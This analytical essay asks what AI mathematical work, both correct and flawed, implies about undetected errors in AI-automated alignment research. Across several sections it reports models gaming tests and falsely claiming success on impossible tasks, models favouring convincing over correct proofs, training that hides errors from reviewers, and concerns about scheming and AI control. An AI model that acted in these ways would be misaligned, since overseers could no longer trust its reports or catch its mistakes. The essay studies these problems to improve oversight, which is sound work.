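# What AI's errors and successes in mathematics say about undetected errors in automated alignment research

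## The question and the concepts it needs

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do alignment research, which involves making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and checking whether they do. AI companies already give parts of this work to their own models and plan to give them more. The models have also begun to write research mathematics, some of it good and some of it wrong. Mathematicians can usually tell which is which, given time. Telling good alignment research from bad is much harder, so people who want to know how far to trust automated alignment research have started to look for clues in the models' mathematical work.

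Two documents show how much the cases can differ. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts because of a wrong sign (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign is a small error. For example, 7 − (5 − 2) is 4, but anyone who forgets to change the second minus to a plus when removing the brackets gets 0. Still, a specialist who finds the error can point to the line, and nobody who understands that line can keep defending it.

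The other document is imaginary but realistic. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) writes a study on whether a new model is honest. It writes a thousand questions, puts them to the model and counts 98% of the answers as truthful. The study, which includes charts and a paragraph on limitations, concludes that the model is honest. Even if the agent marked all thousand answers correctly, its conclusion also covers situations outside the test, including ones where lying would benefit the model, and no answer key exists for those. One reviewer thinks the questions were too easy, another suspects that the model could tell it was being tested, and a third finds the study convincing. None of them can settle the dispute by pointing to a line in the study.

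A *ground truth* is a fact, independent of anyone's opinion, that people can use to mark an output right or wrong. Mathematicians have one here, but the reviewers of the honesty study do not.

### Slop, tasks and errors

*Slop* is AI output that looks competent at first reading but is wrong or empty where it matters. An AI-written museum guide with opening hours and a map is slop if the museum closed years ago. People also use the word more loosely, for text that is plainly bad. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, for example, that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, applied it to the writing in some of OpenAI's manuscripts. Unlike plainly bad text, slop in the stricter sense doesn't put the reader on guard.

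How easily slop gets through depends on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, borrowed from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp task* has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Adding up a restaurant bill and proving a theorem are both crisp tasks. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, for example about which of two translations of a poem is better.

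A fuzzy task can be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues count spotting a bus in a photograph as fuzzy, because people do it at a glance but could not write down the rule they follow. They use the term *hard to supervise* for the troublesome tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed rather than merely uncertain. For example, an employer who hires after a friendly half-hour chat might always prefer the confident candidate. Asking twenty more employers would reduce ordinary uncertainty, but it would not help if they all had the same bias. Whole sciences can be in this position for a while. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to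 drop it.

Two quantities determine how much bad work ends up in use. The *error rate*, e, is the share of outputs that contain a serious error before review. The *catch rate*, d, is the probability that review finds a given serious error. Suppose a cookbook has 100 recipes, and 20 of them have a badly wrong quantity, such as a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon, so e is 0.2. The proofreader finds 18 of the 20, so d is 0.9. The other two go to print, each with an *undetected error*, which is a serious error in work that has passed review and that people rely on.

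If reviewers fix everything they find, undetected errors affect a share e × (1 − d) of the output, which for the cookbook is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If a better author gets only 5 recipes in 100 wrong, but a worse proofreader finds only one of those five, then e is 0.05 and d is 0.2. The printed book then has four wrong recipes in 100, twice as many as before, even though the author made a quarter as many errors.

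Measuring either quantity requires ground truth. A proofreader who has found 18 errors in a set of recipes cannot tell from that alone whether there were 20 or 200. Someone has to establish the number independently, by planting the errors, checking the recipes with a better method, or baking the cakes.

### Proofs, informal and formalised

A proof is a series of statements that ends in the claim being proved. Each statement is a definition, an axiom (a starting assumption), a previously proved result, or a consequence of earlier statements by a rule of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even by definition because it is twice a whole number. If any statement in a proof is not justified in one of these ways, the proof fails. The claim may still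 be true, but it remains unproved until someone finds a valid proof.

Nearly all published mathematical proofs are informal. They mix prose and symbols, and they leave out whatever the author expects other experts to fill in; "by a standard argument" can stand for three pages. People decide whether to accept such a proof by reading it. Mathematicians have settled what is true by consensus for centuries, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A *formalisation* is a translation of a statement and its proof into a language that leaves nothing to fill in. By the standard in *Theorem Proving in Lean*, a tutorial for one such language, the writer must justify every inference and every step of a calculation from earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. This typically takes much more work than writing the informal version.

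*Lean* is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Users seldom write out the smallest steps by hand. Instead, they use tactics, which are helper programs that fill in parts of the argument, and the kernel checks the result. According to the Lean reference manual, a faulty tactic may therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false one accepted. The kernel itself could still be faulty, but a second program can check the same proofs. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a separate checker that can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics, and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original. The checking is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but people must still judge whether that is the statement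 the mathematician had in mind and whether it is of any interest.

### Why mathematics counts as a best case

Mathematics seems to be about the easiest field in which to catch an AI's mistakes. Its statements are true or false, with almost no ambiguity, so a question about correctness has a definite answer even when nobody knows it yet. With enough patience, a reader can also check a proof using only the proof itself and the results it cites, whereas a reader of the honesty study would need to know which questions the agent discarded and how it decided what counted as a lie.

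Automatic checking also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a problem many times, score the attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the problem has a known numerical answer, a program can score each attempt by comparing answers, and if the attempt is a proof in Lean, the kernel can score it, so the score doesn't depend on whether the attempt impressed anyone.

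Errors can be hard to detect even in this best case. A program that compares final answers does not check the reasoning behind them, and most research mathematics has no final answer to compare, only a long informal argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness at that level is hard to establish without expert review. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one of the risks that an international group of mathematicians listed in the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 is that a convincing proof may hide an error almost no one would see. So the favourable conditions hold fully for competition answers and Lean proofs, and more loosely for an informal forty-page argument in a field with a dozen experts.

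### What alignment research consists of

Some alignment research is close to ordinary engineering. A team has a benchmark, such as a measure of how often a coding model cheats on its tests, and looks for a change in training that brings the number down. The team can then rerun the benchmark to see whether the number fell.

Other researchers run experiments to find out what models are like. They write honesty evaluations like the one in the imaginary study. They build *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have some flaw, to study the flaw and test whether their methods detect it. They use *whitebox probes* to examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. In theoretical work, researchers try to define notions such as deception or obedience to correction precisely enough to prove things about them. The proofs are ordinary mathematics, but whether the definitions capture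 what people were worried about is a fuzzy question.

An *overall safety assessment* is a judgement, based on many pieces of research, of how likely an AI system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues use the term more narrowly to mean an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI agent is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

The crisp and fuzzy parts are hard to separate. Automated red teaming, in which one AI attacks another to expose its faults, requires fuzzy judgements even though it looks crisp because an attack works or fails. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to interpret what the other model did and how to present the results. Those choices affect how much the experiment is worth as evidence.

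The question behind all of this work is how a system more capable than today's will behave once it has the opportunity to do serious harm. Nobody can safely answer it by trying, because that would mean giving the new system that opportunity and watching whether it causes the harm the research is meant to prevent. Researchers therefore measure proxies (evaluations, model organisms, probes) and judge how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues regard that judgement as one of the most important hard-to-supervise tasks in the field.

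### Two inferences from mathematics

People draw two opposite lessons from the mathematics.

One argument starts from the fact that AI systems still confidently write wrong proofs, even though correctness in mathematics is definite, the evidence is on the page, and training can reward being right. Alignment research mostly lacks these advantages, so we should expect worse errors there, many of them unnoticed. This is a *best-case argument*, which infers that if a fault persists under favourable conditions, it will be worse under unfavourable ones. It holds only if the favourable conditions are what keeps errors down and errors in the two fields have similar causes.

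The other starts from the successes. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. A few years earlier, language models were unreliable at school arithmetic. The argument is that if models have improved this much in a subject where a careless step can ruin a proof, they should succeed in alignment research too. This inference relies on *transfer*, which is improvement on one kind of task that follows from training or success on another kind. Here the improvement would have to carry over from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot.

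The premises are compatible, because the same model can settle an old conjecture and still get a sign wrong. The conclusions also conflict less than they seem to, because success in mathematics is mostly evidence about the error rate, while the worry about alignment research is at least as much about the catch rate. As with the cookbook, e could fall while undetected errors became more common.

The answer matters mainly to research leads at AI companies, but also to government institutes and funders, because they decide how much alignment research to delegate. They can delegate in stages. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents optimise against metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and assemble the safety assessment. Later, the agents propose whole research programmes and increasingly write the assessments too, which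 leaves human researchers roughly in the position of a funding body reading its grantees' reports. At each stage, the alternative is to use human researchers, who have their own error rate and catch rate.

The decision is unusual because its outcome affects how later decisions are made. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps assess the next. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them.

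## The arguments for and against the inference

The cookbook's proofreader corrected the errors she found. Research reviewers more often reject the whole piece of work, which changes the arithmetic a little. Suppose they accept everything that is correct and reject everything in which they find a serious error. Correct work then makes up 1 − e of the total output, and wrong work that slips past them makes up e(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − ed, so the share of accepted work that is wrong is

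e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. An AI writes 1,000 papers, 300 of which contain a serious error, so e is 0.30. Reviewers with a catch rate of 0.95 reject 285 of those 300 and accept the other 15 along with the 700 good papers. Of the 715 accepted papers, 2.1% are wrong. The table adds a case with worse reviewers, and another with those same reviewers and a better author.

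| e | d | Wrong papers per 1,000 | Wrong papers rejected | Wrong papers accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 300 | 120 | 180 | 20.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 3.1% |

Worse reviewers raise the share of wrong papers among those that reach readers about tenfold. An author who makes a sixth as many errors reverses most of that increase, but the share is still higher than it was with the good reviewers. To bring it down to 2.1% with a catch rate of 40%, the author would need an error rate of about 3.4%.

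In these terms, the pessimistic inference from mathematics is that d will be lower for alignment research, and the optimistic inference is that e will be lower. The outcome depends on the sizes of the two changes.

If reviewers find few errors, either e or d could be low. Suppose they reject only 20 papers in 1,000. Their records would look the same whether the AI wrote 21 bad papers and they missed one, or it wrote 200 and they missed 180, a catch rate of 0.10. About 0.1% of the accepted papers would be wrong in the first case and 18.4% in the second.

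The formula leaves out that reviewers sometimes reject good work and that some errors are much easier to catch than others. It also treats e and d as independent, but the pessimists' main worry is that the training that lowers e may also lower d.

### From slop to a false solution

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, described how slop could lead to disaster. AI control research develops safety measures meant to hold even if an AI deliberately tries to get around them. Wentworth objected that deliberate subversion is a fairly small part of the danger and that slop is a larger one.

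In his scenario, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research but is still far weaker than a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability. The company's alignment team asks it how to make a superintelligence safe, and it produces slop. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and it has little feel for the problem because it has only worked on present-day models. The team concludes that it has a solution, the company goes ahead, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late. The scenario doesn't require anyone to lie or the AI to have a hidden aim.

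Wentworth also considered some precautions the team might take. If it asked the AI to attack its own proposal, the AI would supply arguments that satisfy these particular researchers, because such arguments are much easier to find than a solution. The team could correctly establish that the AI isn't scheming, but that wouldn't improve the proposal. A test meant to distinguish real problem-solving from slop could turn out to measure something else, which Wentworth thinks is what usually happens to experiments in a field that nobody yet understands well.

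All of this is conjecture, since Wentworth extrapolated from how AI companies behave and did not measure e or d. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, replied that the post was a reasonable account of control's limitations, but he rejected the conclusion that control should get only a small part of the research effort.

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of reasoning and agency, made the connection to mathematics in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). He had been trying to use language models in his research. When he described a technical problem and asked for a solution, he got a plausible proof, but close reading showed that one step assumed the conclusion.

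Here is a simple proof with that fault. To show that there are infinitely many primes, take any prime p, and let q be the next prime after it. Since q is larger than p, p is not the largest prime. Since p could be any prime, there is no largest prime, so there are infinitely many. The conclusion is true and each sentence seems plausible, but "let q be the next prime" assumes that there is a next prime, which is what the proof had to establish.

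According to Demski, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and with OpenAI's o1 he took longer to find the flaw. He found it odd that the models reached the conclusion by an invalid step. Checking a step should be easier than inventing a proof, so he would have expected a model that couldn't solve a problem to write valid steps that stopped short of the conclusion, as an honest student does in an exam. He described the models' behaviour as a strong preference for convincingness over correctness when the two conflict.

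If he is right, a better model can be harder to review, and d falls for the same reader as the models improve. But this was one researcher's impression of models that developers have since replaced several times, and he gave no counts. A later account of mathematical research done mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, *what comes with cheap math* (2026), is more favourable. Its author felt that the model had passed "some sort of tipping point" and that the work could now just keep moving. The author still asked the model to verify everything in Lean, and several times found big gaps between what the model claimed and what Lean verified.

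### Why reviewers might miss more of an AI's errors

Human researchers also make mistakes that their reviewers miss. So the pessimistic case counts against delegating alignment research to AI only if an AI's errors are harder to catch than a person's. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why they might be.

One is optimisation pressure. If developers train a model on human approval, they reward work that human judges think is correct. That is nearly the same as rewarding correct work when the judges are reliable, but if they have a systematic blind spot, training removes only the errors they can see.

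Training a model on reviewers' verdicts can either lower or raise the share of accepted papers that are wrong. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 papers are wrong. Of these, 200 have obvious errors, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 100 have subtle errors, which they catch 20% of the time. The reviewers reject 210 papers and accept 90 wrong ones, which make up 11.4% of the accepted papers. If training on these verdicts makes all 200 papers with obvious errors correct, that share falls to 8.2%. But suppose training makes only half of them correct and leaves the other half with subtle errors instead. The overall error rate still falls, from 30% to 20%, but the reviewers now catch only 40 of the 200 wrong papers, so 16.7% of the accepted papers are wrong. Because rejections have dropped from 210 to 40, the developers could easily conclude that the training was very successful.

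Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make kinds of mistakes that people don't, which reviewers therefore don't look for. In their example, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, so the model under test can read what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. This mistake is trivial to find once someone has thought of it, but other leaks are harder to see. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from slight cues in the style, so a model could recognise a test from wording that a human reviewer would never think to check.

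Other reasons concern scale and difficulty. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and hurried reviewers miss more errors. Agents may also start to propose the measures that others use to judge alignment work, and a flaw in such a measure would affect every study that uses it. Eventually a solution might depend on concepts that people can't understand, and human review would then catch almost no errors.

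Most of this is prediction. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. A mistake that no human would make can also be unfamiliar and still obvious. Of these reasons, optimisation pressure seems the best supported by argument, because it assumes only that developers train on human approval and that human judges sometimes approve of wrong work.

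In most sciences, later experiments and practical applications expose errors that reviewers missed, so the catch rate rises over time. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. A mistake in a published proof can often go unnoticed for ten years without hurting anyone, but the catch rate that matters for a safety assessment is the rate on the day a company decides whether to deploy.

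### Errors that occur together

An overall safety assessment combines many studies. Suppose ten studies each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If instead all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and they are wrong exactly when it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Someone reading the studies one at a time could find them equally convincing in both cases.

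Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do. They expect hidden links like this to be more common when AI does the research. Copies of one model share weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data, and models trained against the same automatic scorer inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases.

Extra reviewers also help less when they share blind spots. If five reviewers each catch 40% of serious errors, together they will catch 92% (1 − 0.6⁵) if their misses are independent, but only 40% if they all miss the same errors. A company that has five copies of one model review a paper may therefore gain much less than it expects.

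Even a careful assessor can overlook these dependencies because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of results can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two coins and writes on a card whether they match, knowing either coin or the card alone doesn't help predict the other two, but knowing any two determines the third. Comparing studies in pairs would miss such a link. The links can also change. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

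Mathematics mostly avoids this problem. One valid proof establishes a theorem, however many failed proofs people have written, and a reader can check that proof without estimating how its errors correlate with those of other proofs. So even a perfect record in mathematics would be very little evidence of how well AI systems combine uncertain and overlapping evidence. Safety assessments would be easier if they could rest on a few decisive experiments. An assessor could ask an agent to pick the most important papers from a large collection, but would then depend on the agent's judgement of importance.

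### Whether a more capable AI would still produce slop

A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that produces slop is more or less an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should sound good but fail too, and it will never build the superintelligence in Wentworth's scenario. On this view, slop will disappear as AI systems get stronger.

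Demski answered that people can quickly test ideas for self-improvement by trying each one and discarding it if the system doesn't get better, so it doesn't matter much if most of the ideas are slop. The ideas they keep work in the short term, but some may cause trouble later, and there is no quick test for that. If this is right, a system with a high error rate can still make rapid progress wherever the catch rate is close to 1, and capability research can get ahead using a method that doesn't work for long-term safety.

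The same commenter also argued, in a point that is harder to answer, that companies might build the superintelligence even if the AI produced no slop and simply said it couldn't solve the problem. Avoiding slop would then make no difference. Demski conceded that his position depends on "I don't know" being much better than a convincing wrong answer. It is better only if the people in charge would act on the AI's admission.

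Another objection, raised in the forum discussion of Wentworth's post, is that an AI as good at alignment research as a human expert ought to recognise slop when it produces it. A human expert might write rubbish for an employer who pays by the word and never reads it, but would know that it was rubbish. So an AI capable enough to do the research should also be able to warn its users when its work is bad.

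The reply used the example of a model trained only to predict text. Such a model might write like an excellent researcher after one prompt and like a mediocre researcher after another, because that is the likely continuation. In the second case, it would have no reason to consider whether a better researcher would disagree. A system can therefore be capable of good work without using that ability when it does bad work. Even if the model does detect the problem, it will report it only if something in its training makes it do so.

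That reply shows that the objection isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that capable models will stay silent. Developers train today's models well beyond text prediction and could reward them for admitting doubt. Such training is easiest where developers can tell whether the doubt was justified, so it is again easier in mathematics than in the fuzzier parts of alignment research. A model that reliably flagged its own bad work would raise d even for reviewers who understood little of the subject.

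### Whether mathematics exaggerates the error rate

The best-case argument needs mathematics to be favourable ground. For catching errors it is. For avoiding them it may be unusually bad.

A proof is invalid if any step is wrong. If a proof has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Small errors matter less in many empirical studies. If the agent in the honesty study mislabels three answers out of a thousand, the result moves from 98% to 97.7% or 98.3%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The same rate of small errors can therefore produce serious errors far more often in mathematics than in these studies.

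The choice of problems also complicates the comparison. Good mathematicians have usually tried and failed to solve a famous open problem, so an AI that fails on such problems may still be reliable on ordinary ones. Comparing error rates in mathematics and alignment research would require tasks of similar difficulty, and there is no obvious way to decide how hard an alignment study is compared with a theorem.

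Difficulty may affect how models fail as well as how often. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures aren't error rates for ordinary work, but they suggest that a model facing a task it can't do will often present its work as a success. Some of the central questions in alignment may also be beyond current models.

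These considerations weaken any direct inference from a high e in mathematics to a higher e in alignment research, but they do much less to weaken the worry about d.

### How much alignment research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about d, at least for part of the field. He compares areas of research by how people can evaluate the work. Some areas have a single number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Biology and physics usually have no such number, so people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But experiments and mathematics keep correcting those judgements, and the sciences have a fairly strong record. In philosophy and futurism, people can do little except think and argue, and their disagreements last much longer.

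Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research, which he calls empirical alignment research, resembles biology or physics in that researchers can run another experiment, test what an interpretation predicts and compare the result with other data. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual alignment research, which includes developing threat models, clarifying what agency is and devising an overall strategy. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a first AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that they can't test. If they can safely automate empirical research, they can use it to study and improve how they evaluate conceptual research.

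In the discussion of the essay, one critic doubted that experiments can do this much. The critic had found two figures, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds, for how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The critic explained that one of them rested on a mistaken, unstated assumption about what it measured. A chemical can leave the gap between two cells before the cells have reabsorbed it, so measuring how long it takes to leave doesn't measure how long reabsorption takes. Noticing this takes conceptual thought, which ordinary science constantly depends on.

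Carlsmith agreed about the thought but replied that his distinction concerns evaluation. Once someone suggests that the two experiments timed different events, other scientists can test that. He doesn't count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research either, even though it was an enormous conceptual leap, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

The critic then pointed out that this reply doesn't let readers check an AI's claim that a paper has no flaws in the way they can usually check its claim that a paper has a particular flaw.

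Carlsmith also points out that people usually judge a piece of work by the process behind it as well as its content. Someone who can't follow string theory may still have good reason to trust a textbook on it by several professors in the field. Similarly, people could study how an AI behaves on tasks they can check, or examine its internal activity, to help decide how far to trust it on other tasks.

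Evidence about how the research was done could make up for weak review, but it is harder to get for AI. Carlsmith notes that we often have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that we may lack such reason for a model. According to *what comes with cheap math*, an impressive mathematical model in a paper used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard, but it is weaker evidence now that anyone can have an AI produce one. A good record on checkable tasks is also ambiguous, because a model could have earned it by learning to do good research or by learning to do research that looks good to people.

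Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also want AI to do biology, engineering and business planning, where evaluation is difficult too, and so will spend heavily on solving the problem. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an owner could give an AI an account containing $100,000 and promise it a reward if, after a year's wait and a check for illegal or underhand conduct, the owner can withdraw $1 billion from the account. The owner wouldn't need to know how to judge business plans. If much of the economy works like this, companies can automate it by waiting for results, and they will have less reason to develop the methods that alignment research needs.

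### Whether success belongs to the model or the checker

The optimistic inference faces a different difficulty, which came up in the forum discussion of Wentworth's post. Someone asked whether the slop problem would become apparent in time, since if AI systems were solving long-standing puzzles in physics or biology, people would surely know that they could produce more than slop. A defender of the slop argument answered that the same AIs would make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields and still produce slop in alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve, so it should produce correct work where evaluators can verify it and work that appeals to their biases where they can't.

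The first half of that prediction has come true in mathematics, with results such as the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. But this does little to decide the dispute, because the optimists also expected AI to succeed in mathematics.

A checker can also make an unreliable model look reliable. If only 5% of a model's proofs of a certain kind are valid, and it makes 100 independent attempts to prove a theorem in Lean, the probability that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Lean's kernel rejects the invalid attempts, so to someone who sees only the accepted proofs, the model appears to succeed nearly every time and make no invalid steps. If the same model wrote 100 alignment studies with the same error rate, about 95 would be wrong, and there would be no equivalent checker to reject them.

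The two inferences are therefore asymmetric. When a model confidently presents a wrong proof, even though its developers could score its practice attempts automatically, those favourable conditions have not made it either correct or suitably unsure. That counts against relying on it where conditions are worse, though less strongly if the problem was hard, and because a single mistake can invalidate a proof. When a model succeeds with the help of a checker, that is a reason to delegate other tasks that have a checker, but a much weaker reason to delegate tasks that have none.

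Some successes are evidence of the model's own reliability, such as a long informal proof that it writes on its first attempt, without a program to filter out failures, and that specialists later confirm. Automated checking may still have helped during training, and whether skills learned that way carry over to work that can't be checked is a separate empirical question. But a record of such proofs, with the failures included, would be evidence of a low error rate.

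Comparing the same model's work with and without a checker would show how much of its reliability comes from each. Researchers could give the model problems with known answers and let it test and revise its attempts with Lean or an answer-checking program. Then they could give it equally hard problems without the checker and ask for a single final answer and how confident it is. Independent graders would mark both sets. If 5% of the answers were wrong with the checker and 7% without it, most of the reliability would come from the model, but if 60% were wrong without it, most would come from the checker. It would also matter whether the model's stated confidence fell when its accuracy did.

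Alignment research needs its own version of this test, but it lacks known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. Researchers could use tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, with the expert supplying the ground truth and the non-expert reviewing. Or they could use research projects completed after the model's training cutoff, so that people know the results but the model doesn't. To measure d, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, try to find them. Unlike reviewers of ordinary alignment research, the first team would know how many errors there are.

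## Tests of how often models write wrong proofs with confidence

To estimate the error rate, e, researchers need a batch of an AI system's work that still includes the failures, and graders who can find the errors. In research mathematics, First Proof comes closest to providing both. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so AI systems can't have learned the solutions in training. They have run three rounds, in February, June and October 2026.

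### An ungraded first round

For *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. They tried the questions on public models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) points out that the models' failures were long, neatly typeset proofs that were wrong in substance, rather than answers of "I don't know."

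AI companies and the public then had a week to try the ten problems. Harvard University reported that the AI systems together solved at least six, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and in some cases it was hard to tell how much of the work people had done.

OpenAI's entry shows why a result like this can't provide an error rate. The company used a model it was still training and had ChatGPT help with verification. For some problems, OpenAI staff picked the best of a few attempts, and outsiders can't tell how many bad proofs they discarded. The Sociable reports two assessments by the company, both based on expert feedback. One lists five attempts as having a high chance of being correct, and the other lists those five and problem 2. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Other entries had similar trouble. Almost as soon as the answers came out,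 according to Scientific American, experts were questioning solutions that had at first seemed credible.

### One wrong proof, step by step

One of the ten questions, from the mathematician Martin Hairer, concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory over very rough functions in three-dimensional space. Adding a fixed smooth function to each function drawn from this distribution gives a shifted distribution. Hairer asked whether the shifted distribution is equivalent to the original.

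Two distributions are *equivalent* if they agree on which events have probability zero. They are *mutually singular* if some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are equivalent for a single toss, because both can land either way. If we toss them forever, they become mutually singular, because with probability 1 the long-run share of heads is 50% for the first coin and 51% for the second. So a small change can make two distributions mutually singular when there is infinite detail to compare.

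The correct answer to Hairer's question is that the original and shifted distributions are mutually singular. The model answered that they are equivalent. In outline, its argument goes like this:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, a simpler and better understood distribution.
2. The Gaussian free field is equivalent to its own shifted version.
3. By step 1, the shifted Gaussian free field is also equivalent to the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure. We can therefore go from the Φ⁴₃ measure to the Gaussian free field, from there to its shifted version, and from there to the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure, with an equivalence each time. So the original and shifted measures are equivalent.

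Step 2 follows from the Cameron–Martin theorem, and step 3 is logically valid. But step 1 is false in three dimensions. The model gave no proof or citation for it and wrote only, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory."

The proof reads well because everything that a non-specialist could check is right. The false step is one sentence and sounds like textbook background. The corresponding claim is true in two dimensions, so a reader who half remembers the subject might accept it. Perhaps the best clue is that step 1 makes the problem far too easy. If it were true, Hairer's question would have a three-line answer, and he probably would not have offered it as a research problem.

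The model produced a complete argument for a false statement, which is a different failure from being unable to solve the problem. It wasn't just going along with the user, because the question didn't suggest that the answer was yes.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2025, the same question. It argued for the false answer in all three runs, and in one it made exactly the claim in step 1. On another yes-or-no question, about representation theory, it argued for the wrong answer in both usable runs. Five wrong answers in five runs is striking, but the sample is tiny, and they had picked these questions because First Proof had already described such failures on them. Newer models can do the same thing. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of systems in which several models search for proofs together, includes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a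 problem solved with the value 3/5 and wrongly claimed that a known limit of 2/3 could be improved.

### Four kinds of failure

After the first round, First Proof published comments on what the models got wrong on each question. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted the failures into four kinds.

- *Citation fabrication* means inventing a source or a result. On a question in algebraic topology, several runs cited lemmas that don't exist, and at least one appears to have made up a whole paper.
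- *Premise smuggling* means asserting an important claim without proof or citation, as in step 1 above.
- *Silent reformulation* means solving an easier problem and presenting it as the original. One question asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and it ruled out trivial constructions. The model used a standard recipe that builds the process out of the target distribution, which was exactly what the question had forbidden.
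- A *local-to-global gap* means getting each part right without checking that the parts fit together. On a geometry question, a model showed correctly how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but it never checked that the separate repairs were compatible where they overlapped.

A patient reader without much expertise could catch the first kind by looking up the references. Silent reformulation is harder to notice because the reader must understand the original question well enough to see that the model answered a different one. To catch the other two kinds, the reader needs to know the mathematics.

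Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was correct, and every one relied on at least one claim that the model hadn't justified. None contained a confirmed invented citation, which is the easiest kind of error to look up. The researchers searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had another model judge whether the sentences around them contained an unproved claim. This caught four of the proofs. In the other four, the model had used a real theorem or formula in a setting where it doesn't hold, without any such phrases. Giving the model a library of genuine papers, a popular remedy for invented references, wouldn't have fixed any of the eight.

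The study was small and tested a weak model, so its proportions are little evidence about today's best systems. But referees noticed something similar in stronger systems in First Proof's second round. The AI solutions tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, where care matters most, which is close to the definition of slop. Sometimes they justified those steps by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that don't contain the result.

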